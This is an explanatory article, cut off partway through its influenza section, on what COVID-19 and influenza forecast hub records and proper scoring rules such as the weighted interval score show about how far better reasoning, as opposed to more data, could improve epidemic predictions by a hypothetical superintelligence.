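# What epidemic forecasting track records reveal about the predictive limits of superintelligence

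## How is a forecast scored, and what could a superintelligence improve?

Epidemic forecasting means predicting, usually with probabilities, how many people an infectious disease will infect, hospitalize or kill. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (Held and Meyer, 2018) dates its mathematical form to 1971, when Baroyan and colleagues predicted the course of an influenza epidemic in the main cities of the Soviet Union. Research teams have submitted forecasts of the same quantities in a common format, before the outcomes were known, since 2013 for influenza and since 2020 for COVID-19. Evaluators have then scored the forecasts against the outcomes. The archive of these forecasts now holds many millions of dated predictions.

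That archive bears on whether a superintelligence would foresee epidemics and the societies they spread through, or whether something other than intelligence limits the forecasts. If teams miss a wave because they reason badly from the available figures, a better reasoner would catch it. If they miss it because nobody measured what mattered, a better reasoner with the same figures would probably miss it too. If the wave depended on a chance event, such as an infected traveller boarding a plane, perhaps no forecaster could have done more than give it a probability.

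A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Developers define the word slightly differently, but it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The US government uses the term more broadly. An order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*).

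### What a forecast hub collects

A forecast hub is a project that collects forecasts from many teams in one format before the outcomes are known, then scores them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Reich Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) reports that more than 90 research groups submitted tens of millions of predictions to it. Each prediction has a place (such as California), a quantity (such as the deaths reported in one week) and a horizon (how far ahead the forecast looks). Teams could submit death forecasts for 1 to 20 weeks ahead, though most evaluations cover 1 to 4.

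Much of the record's value comes from the filing dates, because no one can adjust a model to fit a wave that hasn't happened yet. The hub did allow some exceptions to its deadline. Of the 3,555 submissions that Cramer and colleagues evaluated, 230 were filed or updated more than a day late. In each case the team attested that it was correcting a coding error and had used only data available by the deadline.

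The hub asked teams for 23 quantiles for each prediction of deaths. A quantile is a value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability, so a team expects the count to exceed its 97.5% quantile one time in 40. The 50% quantile is the median. A prediction interval is a range between two quantiles that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. For example, the 95% prediction interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile.

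The hub also asked for "unconditional" forecasts, which account for everything that might happen in the meantime, including new restrictions and new variants. In practice, most teams made assumptions about policy and behaviour and forecast from there. This made their work more like a scenario projection, which describes what would happen if stated assumptions held, but the evaluators still scored it as a forecast.

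The hub itself submitted two entries, a baseline and an ensemble. The baseline is a naive forecast whose median for each coming week equals last week's count, with a spread based on the size of past week-to-week changes. It contains no epidemiology, so a team that fails to beat it has added nothing useful to last week's count. The ensemble combines the forecasts of several models. At first the hub averaged the teams' values at each quantile level, and from late July 2020 it took their median, which is less sensitive to a single extreme forecast. If five teams put the upper end of an interval at 120, 130, 140, 150 and 900, the average is 288 and the median is 140.

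Forecasts are scored against reported counts, not the number of people who fell ill or died that week. States report late, clear backlogs in a single day and revise old figures, so a forecaster of reported deaths has to predict how officials will report them as well as how the virus will spread. On 11 occasions a state's weekly deaths came out negative because officials had removed earlier deaths from the total, and Cramer and colleagues dropped those weeks from the scoring.

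Much of the difficulty the virus itself poses for forecasters comes from compounding. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Starting from 100 infections, the fifth round of transmission produces about 161 new infections if R is 1.1 and about 371 if R is 1.3. An error of 0.2 in R, which would be easy to make early in a wave, more than doubles the result here. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, used estimates of R to sort weeks into increasing, peak, decreasing and low phases so they could compare the same team's forecasts across phases.

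### Coverage and the weighted interval score

The simplest check on a probabilistic forecast is coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated prediction intervals. A team's 95% intervals should contain the outcome about 95% of the time. If they contain it half the time, the team is overconfident. Coverage has to be measured over many forecasts, because even a good forecaster's 95% intervals miss about once in 20. If forecasts for fifty states miss in the same week for the same reason, they are much weaker evidence than fifty independent misses.

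Another weakness of coverage is that a team could reach 95% with useless forecasts, by filing extremely wide intervals 19 times out of 20 and extremely narrow ones the rest of the time. Held and Meyer cite the field's standard aim, which is to "maximize sharpness subject to calibration". Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are, and calibration is how well the stated probabilities match what happens.

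The weighted interval score (WIS) puts both into one number. It is a penalty, so lower is better, and it rises with the width of a forecast's intervals and with the distance by which they miss. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) set out the formula in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, and it has since become the de facto standard among epidemic forecasters, according to *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater. The building block is the score of a single interval. Write *y* for the outcome, *l* and *u* for the lower and upper ends of the interval, and α for the probability that the interval leaves outside, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Then

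$$\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The first term is the width. The second applies only if the outcome falls below the interval and the third only if it falls above. With a median *m* and *K* intervals, the whole score is

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

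The factor 2/α ensures that a team minimises its expected penalty by reporting the quantiles it believes in. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Suppose a team considers raising the upper end of its 95% interval by one death. The extra width adds 1 point to the penalty whatever the outcome, but removes 2/0.05 = 40 points if the outcome lies above the interval. These effects balance on average when the chance of such an outcome is 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is the probability that a 95% interval should leave above its upper end.

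For example, a forecast of a state's weekly deaths might have a median of 100, a 50% interval from 90 to 110 and a 95% interval from 70 to 140. The baseline forecast for the same week has a median of 80, a 50% interval from 65 to 95 and a 95% interval from 30 to 130. The state then reports 150 deaths, which is above both 95% intervals.

| Part of the score | Forecast | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from median, times 0.5 | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 70 × 0.5 = 35 |
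| 50% interval score, times 0.25 | (20 + 4 × 40) × 0.25 = 45 | (30 + 4 × 55) × 0.25 = 62.5 |
| 95% interval score, times 0.025 | (70 + 40 × 10) × 0.025 = 11.75 | (100 + 40 × 20) × 0.025 = 22.5 |
| Sum | 81.75 | 120 |
| WIS (sum divided by 2.5) | 32.7 | 48 |

The ratio is 0.68, so the forecast's penalty was about a third lower than the baseline's on this one occasion. Width accounts for only 2.7 of the forecast's 32.7 points, and the rest is the penalty for predicting too low.

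If the forecast in the example kept its median of 100 but narrowed its intervals to 99–101 and 98–102, its WIS would rise to 49. It would then lose to the baseline despite having a better median, because its intervals would be too narrow. If the original forecast stood but the state reported 85 deaths, the forecast would score 7.7 and the baseline 5, so the baseline would win. Evaluators therefore average scores over many weeks and places before comparing forecasters.

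Average scores can mislead because teams skip weeks. Suppose the baseline scores 10 in calm weeks and 100 in surges. Team A forecasts every week and scores 8 and 80, while team B forecasts only in calm weeks and scores 9. Team B has a much lower average, though team A did better whenever both made a forecast. The hubs therefore use relative WIS, which compares a model's WIS with the baseline's through pairwise comparisons. For each pair of models, evaluators take the ratio of mean scores on the forecasts that both filed. They then take the geometric mean of each model's ratios and divide it by the baseline's geometric mean. In this example, team A gets 0.8 and team B gets 0.9. A value below 1 is better than the baseline. The US hub's ensemble achieved 0.61 for deaths, which means 39% less error than the baseline.

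The choice of score can change which forecast ranks higher, mostly when all the forecasts are far off. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, the second a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is slightly better for the first forecast, whose wider spread gave 190 a higher probability. The WIS, where lower is better, is 87.8 for the second forecast and 103.9 for the first, because the second's quantiles were closer to 190. If the count is hospital beds, the second forecast seems more useful, since managers planning for its 95% quantile would have prepared 128 beds, against 118 with the first. Bracher and colleagues acknowledge that the logarithmic score may suit users for whom a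 single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

### The best attainable score

The WIS measures a forecast's error, but working out how much of that error a more capable forecaster could have avoided requires splitting it into components. The arithmetic is easiest with a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability. If a forecaster gives probability *q* to an event, the penalty is (*q* − 1)² if it happens and *q*² if it does not.

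Suppose that, given everything a forecaster has to go on, the chance that hospital admissions in a certain county will rise next week is 0.3. A forecaster who says 0.5 pays 0.25 whatever happens. One who says 0.3 pays 0.49 with probability 0.3 and 0.09 with probability 0.7, which averages 0.21. No other answer does better. For a true chance *p*, a line of algebra gives the expected penalty as

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

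The last term is the part of the score due to bad reasoning, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. The term *p*(1 − *p*) does not contain *q*, so the forecaster cannot change it. When *p* is 0.3, this term is 0.21, and bad reasoning accounts for the remaining 0.04 of the 0.25.

This works because the Brier score is proper. Held and Meyer warn against using the plain distance between the probability and the outcome, which is improper. In the county example, an honest forecast of 0.3 would receive an average penalty of 0.42 under that rule, while a forecast of 0 would receive only 0.3. Because the rule rewards false certainty, a record scored with it would be useless for judging what anyone knew.

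*Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) states this split for any proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. The expected loss is the sum of an "epistemic loss", which is the distance between the stated probabilities and the true ones, and an "irreducible loss", which remains even when the forecaster states the true probabilities. The irreducible loss is the best attainable expected score, achieved by a forecaster who draws every valid inference from the available information. A superintelligence limited to a given set of data could match that score but not beat it on average.

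The WIS is proper too, so it has a floor of the same kind. Suppose the weekly count varies around its expected value along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30, and no available information narrows the curve. A perfect reasoner would report the right quantiles every week and still average a WIS of about 17. If the baseline averaged 28 over the same weeks, the best possible relative WIS would be about 0.6. A team at 0.65 would then have little left to gain from better reasoning, even though its score is far from zero.

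More data lowers the floor. Return to the county, and suppose that a wastewater test sorts such counties into two equal groups, one in which admissions rise with chance 0.1 and one in which they rise with chance 0.5. The average chance is still 0.3. The best attainable scores in the two groups are 0.09 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.17. So the test is worth 0.04 to a perfect reasoner, down from 0.21, and it is worth nothing to a forecaster who ignores it and goes on saying 0.5. For the forecaster who began at 0.25, the whole account is

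$$0.25 = 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.17$$

Better reasoning removes the first 0.04, the test removes the second 0.04, and 0.17 remains for anyone who has only the test result. These numbers are invented, and neither kind of improvement necessarily brings the total to zero. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves the general result that when each body of information contains the previous one, the expected score is the sum of the losses at each step plus a remainder.

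One of its examples shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated and still forecast poorly. Suppose an event has a 0.9 chance of happening in half of all cases and a 0.1 chance in the other half, and a forecaster who could tell the cases apart says 0.5 every time. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time, but gets a Brier score of 0.25, against 0.09 for someone who uses the distinction. Recalibration, which relabels a forecaster's probabilities to match past frequencies, cannot close the 0.16 gap because the stated probabilities are the same in both kinds of case. Forecasts in a hub can therefore have good coverage and still leave out a lot of information that a superintelligence could use.

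The share of error that is irreducible also depends on the score, so a claim that no intelligence could eliminate some fixed percentage of forecast error means little unless the score is specified. In a worked example in *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of predicted probabilities in machine learning, a Brier score of 0.71 consists of 0.26 of epistemic loss and 0.45 of irreducible loss. With more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up several squared errors, so it can be higher than in the county example. For the same predictions, the logarithmic loss of 1.12 consists of 0.48 of epistemic loss and 0.64 of irreducible loss. The best possible model would therefore keep 63% of the error under the Brier score and 57% under logarithmic loss.

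### Chance and information

Scientists usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from imperfect knowledge and could be reduced by study or data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance events and remains even when the model and its parameters are known exactly. An epidemiologist who does not know R has epistemic uncertainty. Learning R precisely would still leave aleatoric uncertainty about whether a particular patient will infect nobody or twenty people.

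These two kinds of uncertainty match poorly with the two parts of a score, although the literature on scoring uses "aleatoric loss" as another name for irreducible loss. Suppose a hospital has this morning's admissions on a computer that forecasters cannot reach. Their uncertainty about those admissions is epistemic, since one telephone call would resolve it. But the score counts it as irreducible, since no analysis of the data they have will reveal the number. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* uses a more careful label, irreducible at the level of the stated information.

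The "true chance" in the county example is also relative to what the forecaster knows. Suppose someone tosses a coin, peeks at it and covers it. The chance of heads is one half for the people watching and 0 or 1 for the person who peeked, and both are right. Likewise, 0.3 was the right probability for a forecaster without the wastewater test, and once the result is in, the right probability is 0.1 or 0.5. A third forecaster with better instruments might be right to say 0.02 or 0.8. *Classifier Calibration* states that the irreducible loss is zero, meaning that forecasts can be both certain and correct, only if the information about each case is enough to determine its outcome. Whether instruments could ever collect that much information about an epidemic is an empirical question that can't be settled by algebra.

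People who expect a great deal from superintelligence can fairly reply that reasoning and data are easier to separate in theory than in practice. A very capable AI could look beyond the dataset a university team uses. It might find the answer in existing pharmacy sales, virus genomes and school absences, or work out which 200 people to test on Monday. Finding the answer in existing data still counts as reasoning if the information held includes everything within reach. On that definition, the gap between present forecasts and the best attainable score could be much wider than the gap between one hub team and another. Choosing whom to test is data collection, which intelligence makes more efficient. The new data improve the best attainable score, but only as fast as laboratories and clinics can work, and only as far as the thing measured bears on the outcome.

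A harder problem is that nobody can work out the best attainable score from a record of forecasts, though evaluators can estimate some related quantities. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that any strictly proper score (one that only the true probabilities optimise) splits into uncertainty, resolution and reliability. For the county, uncertainty is 0.21, the score from always stating the long-run frequency. Resolution is 0.04, the improvement from sorting counties into groups whose frequencies differ, and reliability is the penalty for stating probabilities that do not match those frequencies. But this analysis helps only when several cases share the same forecast, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, and two epidemic forecasts with 23 quantiles each will almost never be identical. Even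 where the analysis works, it describes only the information that forecasters used, not what a better forecaster would have found in the same data.

The true chance of a rise in hospital admissions is harder to define for a new disease. When there are thousands of comparable counties and weeks, it has a clear meaning as the frequency of rises among them. But the first winter of a pandemic happens only once, so a forecaster has to decide which earlier events it resembles before calculating a frequency. Two excellent reasoners might choose different events, and one season's outcome would give little evidence about whose choice was better.

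Estimates of the floor therefore have to come partly from outside the scores. One method is to simulate an epidemic many times with the same parameters and measure how far the runs differ. That spread is a floor for any forecaster who knows the model and its starting point but not the chance events to come, and it is only as realistic as the model. Another method is to compare many strong forecasting methods that use the same data. If they all stall at about the same score, there may be little more to learn from the data. That inference is weaker than it looks, because the methods may share a blind spot that a superintelligence might not have.

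## How well were COVID-19 cases and deaths predicted?

Forecasters predicted US COVID-19 deaths fairly well up to four weeks ahead. They predicted cases much less well, and did worst when a wave was building. Many of the same teams made both kinds of forecast in the same format, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much of the error came from the forecasters and how much from the information they had.

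### Deaths in the United States

Cramer and colleagues scored death forecasts over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The forecasts covered 55 locations: the 50 states, four other jurisdictions and the country as a whole. The evaluation included 556,050 predictions from 27 individual models, one of them the hub's baseline, and the hub's ensemble. Eighteen models, about two-thirds, beat the baseline at horizons of one to four weeks, but three of them did so only narrowly, with a relative WIS of 0.98 or 0.99.

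The ensemble scored best, at 0.61, and its intervals were close to well calibrated. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, and its 50% intervals contained 53%. Two individual models came close, at 0.63 and 0.64. The best performers included both simulations of transmission and models that mostly extrapolated curves, so neither approach had a decisive advantage. One model's penalty was more than three times the baseline's. Overconfidence was the most common fault, and three models' 95% intervals contained only about a third of outcomes.

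The ensemble stood out for its consistency. It ranked in the top half for more than 75% of its predictions and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. But it made the single best forecast less often than any other model, because it used a median, and extreme forecasts sometimes turn out to be right.

For almost any week and state, some team did better than the ensemble using data available at the time. A superintelligence that knew which team to trust each week could have beaten the ensemble without any new data. But the gap between the ensemble and the forecast that turned out best exaggerates how much improvement was possible, because when 27 forecasts are scattered around a number, one will usually land close to it by luck.

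Errors grew with the horizon for every model. From one week to four, the baseline's average WIS rose from 35.8 to 70.1, while the lowest average among the models rose 60%, from 24.9 to 39.9. The best score was 30% below the baseline's at one week and 43% below it at four. *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern using formal statistical tests and a different benchmark, a simple time-series model. No team beat that model at one week, but some did at three and four weeks. Over a single week the count usually changes little, so a good forecaster has little room to improve on a simple one.

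Only two teams regularly forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states. Their average penalty at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times the penalty at one week, though Cramer and colleagues give the range as three to five times in their abstract. The biggest part of the increase came from forecasts that were too low. When forecasting five months ahead, the teams gave too little probability to another wave.

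### Cases in the United States

Lopez and colleagues did a similar evaluation of about 9.7 million case forecasts that 24 teams submitted between July 2020 and December 2021. These amount to fewer than 9.7 million independent tests, because 97% of the forecasts were for individual counties, whose counts rise and fall together.

Seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. Lopez and colleagues write in their abstract that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, which is more favorable than these counts, but they write in their discussion that few did.

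The teams were also badly overconfident. Only one, LNQ-ens1, had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes at each of the county, state and national levels. The lowest coverage for any team's 95% intervals was 23%. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any level. LNQ-ens1 combined three machine-learning models, which its makers weighted by hand each week. It stopped submitting in June 2021, so its record doesn't include the Delta or Omicron waves.

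During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the forecasts' 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the reported case counts. In November 2020, this was true even of the ensemble's forecasts for the following week. After several such periods, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. The last set it posted had the worst scores in the record, and in most locations the reported count fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

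Teams tended to recognise a wave late and then expect it to last too long. They forecast increases most often for weeks that turned out to be peaks. While cases were rising, the ensemble and other teams often predicted a possible or probable increase, but did not foresee how fast it would be. Later corrections to the data explain little of this. When Lopez and colleagues removed weeks with revised counts, or weeks with implausible values, their results barely changed.

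### Europe, Germany and Poland

Two European evaluations tested whether the American pattern held elsewhere. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, by Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, scored forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. The individual models had a median relative WIS of 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline, while the ensemble's was 0.71. The ensemble beat 83% of the models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths.

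*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) covered only 13 teams and ten weeks, from October to December 2020, when the second wave was rising and both governments were tightening restrictions. But the researchers registered their evaluation rules four days before the first forecasts were due, so they could not choose a flattering measure afterwards.

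The table gives each ensemble's penalty as a fraction of the baseline's. The European figures are medians across countries, and the others are ratios of the average penalties over the ten weeks.

| Ensemble compared with baseline | Cases, 1 week | Cases, longer horizon | Deaths, 1 week | Deaths, longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 European countries (longer = 4 weeks) | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
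| Germany (longer = 2 weeks) | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Poland (longer = 2 weeks) | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

In all three rows, the ensemble lost much of its advantage on cases as the horizon grew, but little or none on deaths. At one week, cases were not clearly harder to predict than deaths. In Germany, the ensemble's case forecasts were hardly better than a flat line after two weeks, partly because German cases stayed flat for about half the study, which made that baseline unusually hard to beat. The agreement between these studies and the American ones is weaker evidence than it looks, because some teams took part in several hubs.

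Results for ensembles differ somewhat between studies. In Germany and Poland the ensemble was good but did not clearly dominate, and several single models matched or beat it. Ten weeks may be too short to tell which approach is better. In the European hub, the method of combining forecasts also mattered. When Sherratt and colleagues combined the same individual forecasts using a plain average, the ensemble's penalty for deaths one week ahead was 1.81 times the baseline's, compared with 0.61 times using a median.

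Several of the mistakes described in the German and Polish study look avoidable. In early November most models overshot in Germany, where a partial lockdown and new testing rules had probably flattened the curve. One entry, which averaged the judgements of experts and laypeople, adapted faster than many models, perhaps because people could take account of the restrictions before their effects appeared in the data. In December most models predicted too few German deaths. Total cases had levelled off, but cases among the oldest people were still rising, and most models ignored age. In Poland officials added 22,000 old cases to the record on a single day, and only two teams, both based in Poland, explicitly allowed for it.

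A better reasoner with access to the news and to case counts by age could probably have avoided much of this error. These examples support the view that greater intelligence could still improve forecasts a good deal, although the study gives no estimate of how much of the total error came from such oversights.

### Why deaths were easier

People who die of COVID-19 usually die weeks after infection, and many have been counted as cases by then, so a forecaster predicting deaths three weeks ahead is partly predicting what will happen to people who have already tested positive. In the American evaluation, 24 of the 28 death models used case counts as an input. Case forecasters had no comparable early signal in the standard surveillance data.

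A simplified example shows how much this helps. Suppose that 1% of reported cases die, in equal numbers two, three and four weeks after the report. Cases have been steady at 10,000 a week, so deaths are steady at 100 a week. A new variant then makes cases double every week, and a forecaster who does not know this predicts that both counts will stay flat.

| Weeks ahead | Actual cases | Cases ÷ forecast | Actual deaths | Deaths ÷ forecast |
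|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 4 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 80,000 | 8 | 133 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 16 | 233 | 2.3 |

The forecaster is equally ignorant about cases and deaths, but the death forecast is exactly right for two weeks. After four weeks it is too low by a factor of 2.3, while the case forecast is too low by a factor of 16. The death forecast is accurate at first because deaths occur some time after cases are reported. That delay also varies from person to person, so the deaths from a sudden jump in cases are spread over several weeks.

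Sherratt and colleagues give similar reasons for the European results. One infection typically leads to the next in less than a week, so a case forecast more than two weeks ahead is accurate only if transmission and testing stay stable for several rounds of infection. Death reports also contained fewer errors than case reports and were corrected less often. The slow effect of vaccination may also have made deaths easier to predict by making their trends more gradual.

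Success in forecasting deaths is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it appears. The death baseline uses only past deaths, so a team could beat it just by noticing that cases had risen. The relative WIS of 0.61 includes credit for that step, which took little skill. The death forecasts were also less useful as a warning, because by the time a rise in deaths is easy to predict, the infections that will cause it have already happened.

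The contrast between case and death forecasts is evidence that a lack of data limited case forecasts more than weak reasoning did. Teams of similar ability did much better at forecasting deaths, where case counts gave them an early signal. The comparison is imperfect because case counts are also noisier than death counts and depend on who gets tested. Still, anyone who expects a superintelligence to fix case forecasts through better reasoning alone needs to explain where it would find a similar early signal.

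### What averages hide

Hospitals and governments need forecasts most when a trend is about to change. Those weeks are a minority of the record, so forecasts can have a good average score and still fail in most of them. Suppose a team's 95% intervals contain 97% of outcomes in 40 calm weeks and 45% in ten weeks of rapid growth. Its overall coverage is 87%, which looks like mild overconfidence, but a hospital that relied on the intervals during the growth weeks would have found them wrong more often than right.

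Comparison with the baseline can also hide failure. If a state's weekly deaths rise from 100 to 300 over four weeks, a forecast of 140 beats the baseline's forecast of 100 but still leaves the state unprepared.

The death forecasts also had this problem, though less severely. Cramer and colleagues examined several waves and found that the models generally predicted too few deaths while numbers were rising and too many while they were falling. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time in the North Dakota and Florida waves. They contained it at least 95% of the time in Louisiana and Michigan, but only because they were very wide.

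Cramer and colleagues also warn against judging forecasters only on turning points. Anyone who predicted a surge every week would score well on a test restricted to surges. Such a test would also make honest forecasters look worse than they are, because even perfectly calibrated intervals sometimes miss, and upward misses cluster in the weeks that turn out to be surges. Some of the drop in coverage during growth phases therefore comes from choosing those weeks afterwards. That effect can't explain the whole problem with case forecasts, because the teams' 50% intervals contained at most 36% of outcomes across all weeks.

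Part of this error came from poor reasoning, which teams could have corrected without new data. When cases were rising or falling, the baseline beat most teams even though it always predicts no change. According to Lopez and colleagues, this was only because its intervals were wider. A team that had checked its own past errors could have widened its intervals and improved its score. Wider intervals would have reflected the uncertainty more accurately, but would not have helped a hospital decide which week to cancel operations.

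Omicron is harder to classify. Scientists in southern Africa had reported the variant and its rapid spread in late November 2021, so teams had public evidence of what was coming when they filed their December forecasts. A superintelligence might have learned much more from that evidence than they did, but before the variant appeared it would have had no Omicron cases to reason from.

### Did forecasting fail?

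The best-known critique, *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020), argued that epidemic forecasting had a dubious record before the pandemic and had then misled governments into harmful decisions. It compared prominent projections from the spring of 2020 with what followed.

| Projection | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds needed in New York State | up to 140,000 | 18,569 patients in hospital on 10 April |
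| Deaths in Georgia in the month after reopening | over 23,000 | 896 |
| US deaths per day on 1 June | about 3,000 | 731 |
| Total US deaths by the end of June if states reopened | 350,000 | about 122,700 |

They also cited older misses, such as a 2009 projection that swine flu would kill 3,100 to 65,000 people in the UK, where 457 died. They argued that short-range forecasts could fail too, since some models had been wrong about even the next day's deaths. Part of their evidence came from *A case study in model failure*, in which Chin, Samia and colleagues examined four models' predictions of daily deaths in New York.

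These errors are very large, and officials used some of the forecasts to plan. But the list is a weak measure of forecasting in general, because Ioannidis and colleagues chose the examples, largely from news coverage, and did not count the forecasts that turned out well. They make the same complaint about a rival dataset of 72 historic epidemics, which they say has "astounding selection bias". Several of the projections also described what would happen under stated conditions, and people may have changed their behavior because of the projections.

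One forecast in Ioannidis and colleagues' table of failures turned out to be correct. In June 2020 Ashish Jha, who directed the Harvard Global Health Institute, said that US deaths would pass 200,000 sometime in September. Ioannidis and colleagues counted this as a failure because daily deaths soon fell well below the level Jha had assumed, though the August version of their paper noted that deaths had since risen again. The total passed 200,000 in late September.

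Other critics disagreed about what had failed. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog narrowed the claim in its title, *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). According to *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis considered forecasts necessary but unreliable, whereas Taleb, a risk theorist, thought it was a mistake to base decisions on single-number forecasts when the underlying process can produce extreme outcomes. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that serious modellers report whole distributions. The hubs required this, but the projections in the Ioannidis group's own table mostly reached the public as single figures.

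Hub organisers reply that short-term, probabilistic, combined forecasts were useful, at least for deaths. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who include organisers of the US hub, reported that its ensemble forecasts of deaths were reliable at every horizon up to four weeks, and contrasted them with forecasts of cases and hospitalizations.

The two sides measured different things. Ioannidis and colleagues compared single projections, often for a month or a season ahead, with the outcome, and asked whether governments should have acted on them. The hubs compared probability distributions for the next few weeks with a naive forecast. A model can do well on the second test and fail the first. The two sides also covered different periods. The US evaluation of deaths began in late April 2020, when the first wave was already declining, so it leaves out the weeks when the most damaging projections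 appeared. Neither side measured whether the forecasts improved decisions.

The errors also differed in direction. The projections in Ioannidis's table were far too high, while the hub forecasts were usually too low when waves were growing. A bias that changes with the phase of the epidemic is harder to correct than a constant one, because the correction requires knowing the current phase, which is hard to identify at the time.

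Later evidence on cases mostly supports the critics. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) examined case forecasts for four weeks ahead. About two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that cases would stay the same, and a third did worse than extending a straight line. Lopez and colleagues found a similar result for states, where 15 of 22 teams failed to beat the baseline.

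Chharia and colleagues used average percentage error, which ignores the forecasts' intervals and caps the error at 100% for forecasts that are too low but not for those that are too high. In the third wave, one group of models had an average error of 1,421%. Chharia and colleagues also concluded that ensembles were no better than other approaches. But their ensemble category included many models besides the hub's own ensemble, and even the hub's baseline, so this finding does little to undermine the hub's result.

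Ioannidis and colleagues also listed the causes of failure and said which ones could be fixed. Better data would help, though they thought poor data might be unavoidable early in a pandemic. Modellers could drop the unrealistic assumption that everyone mixes equally with everyone else, and could share their code so that others can find mistakes. But exponential growth magnifies small errors in a model's inputs, and they called this problem "inherently impossible to fix". A superintelligence could reduce those errors, but the growth would still magnify any that remained.

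## How well is influenza predicted after a decade of practice?

Forecasters had to learn about COVID-19, a new disease, while it spread. Influenza returns almost every winter, and American teams have forecast it in a shared format since 2013. If repetition and feedback could make epidemic forecasts nearly certain, that should have happened first with influenza, but so far it hasn't. Combined forecasts a few weeks ahead reliably beat the baseline but still miss many of the steep rises and falls.

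### The FluSight challenge

In the early 2010s researchers had many influenza models, but most published their results months or years after the season, and they predicted different quantities and scored them differently. The CDC launched a public challenge for the 2013–14 season to compare models while the season was under way, according to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report. The project, now called FluSight, has run every season since except 2020–21, when there was very little influenza.

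At first, teams forecast the share of doctor's visits that were for influenza-like illness, meaning fever with a cough or sore throat. They also forecast when the season would start and peak, and how high the peak would be. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* compared 14 models from 11 teams. The forecasts were most accurate for the height of the peak and the next few weeks, and were generally poor for when the season would start or peak.

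During the pandemic, people changed when they went to the doctor, and COVID-19 causes symptoms similar to those of influenza. In 2021–22 FluSight therefore switched to forecasting weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza, up to four weeks ahead, for each state and the whole country. The baseline and the ensemble work much as they did in the COVID-19 hub. The new target was more reliable, but teams had very little history to learn from because hospitals did not have to report influenza admissions until February 2022.

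### What practice has improved

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten seasons of forecasts, six of doctor visits and four of hospital admissions. No type of model was consistently best. Statistical models, which extrapolate patterns in past data, generally did better than machine learning models and simulations of transmission in the first six seasons, but had no consistent advantage in the last four. The FluSight ensemble was among the top forecasts every season.

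Teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast more accurately, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. Practice may have improved their forecasts, or weaker teams may have been more likely to quit. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* reports that one team had the best overall score in four consecutive seasons, from 2014–15 to 2017–18, which fits either explanation. The association also can't show whether the field as a whole improved, because it compares teams with one another.

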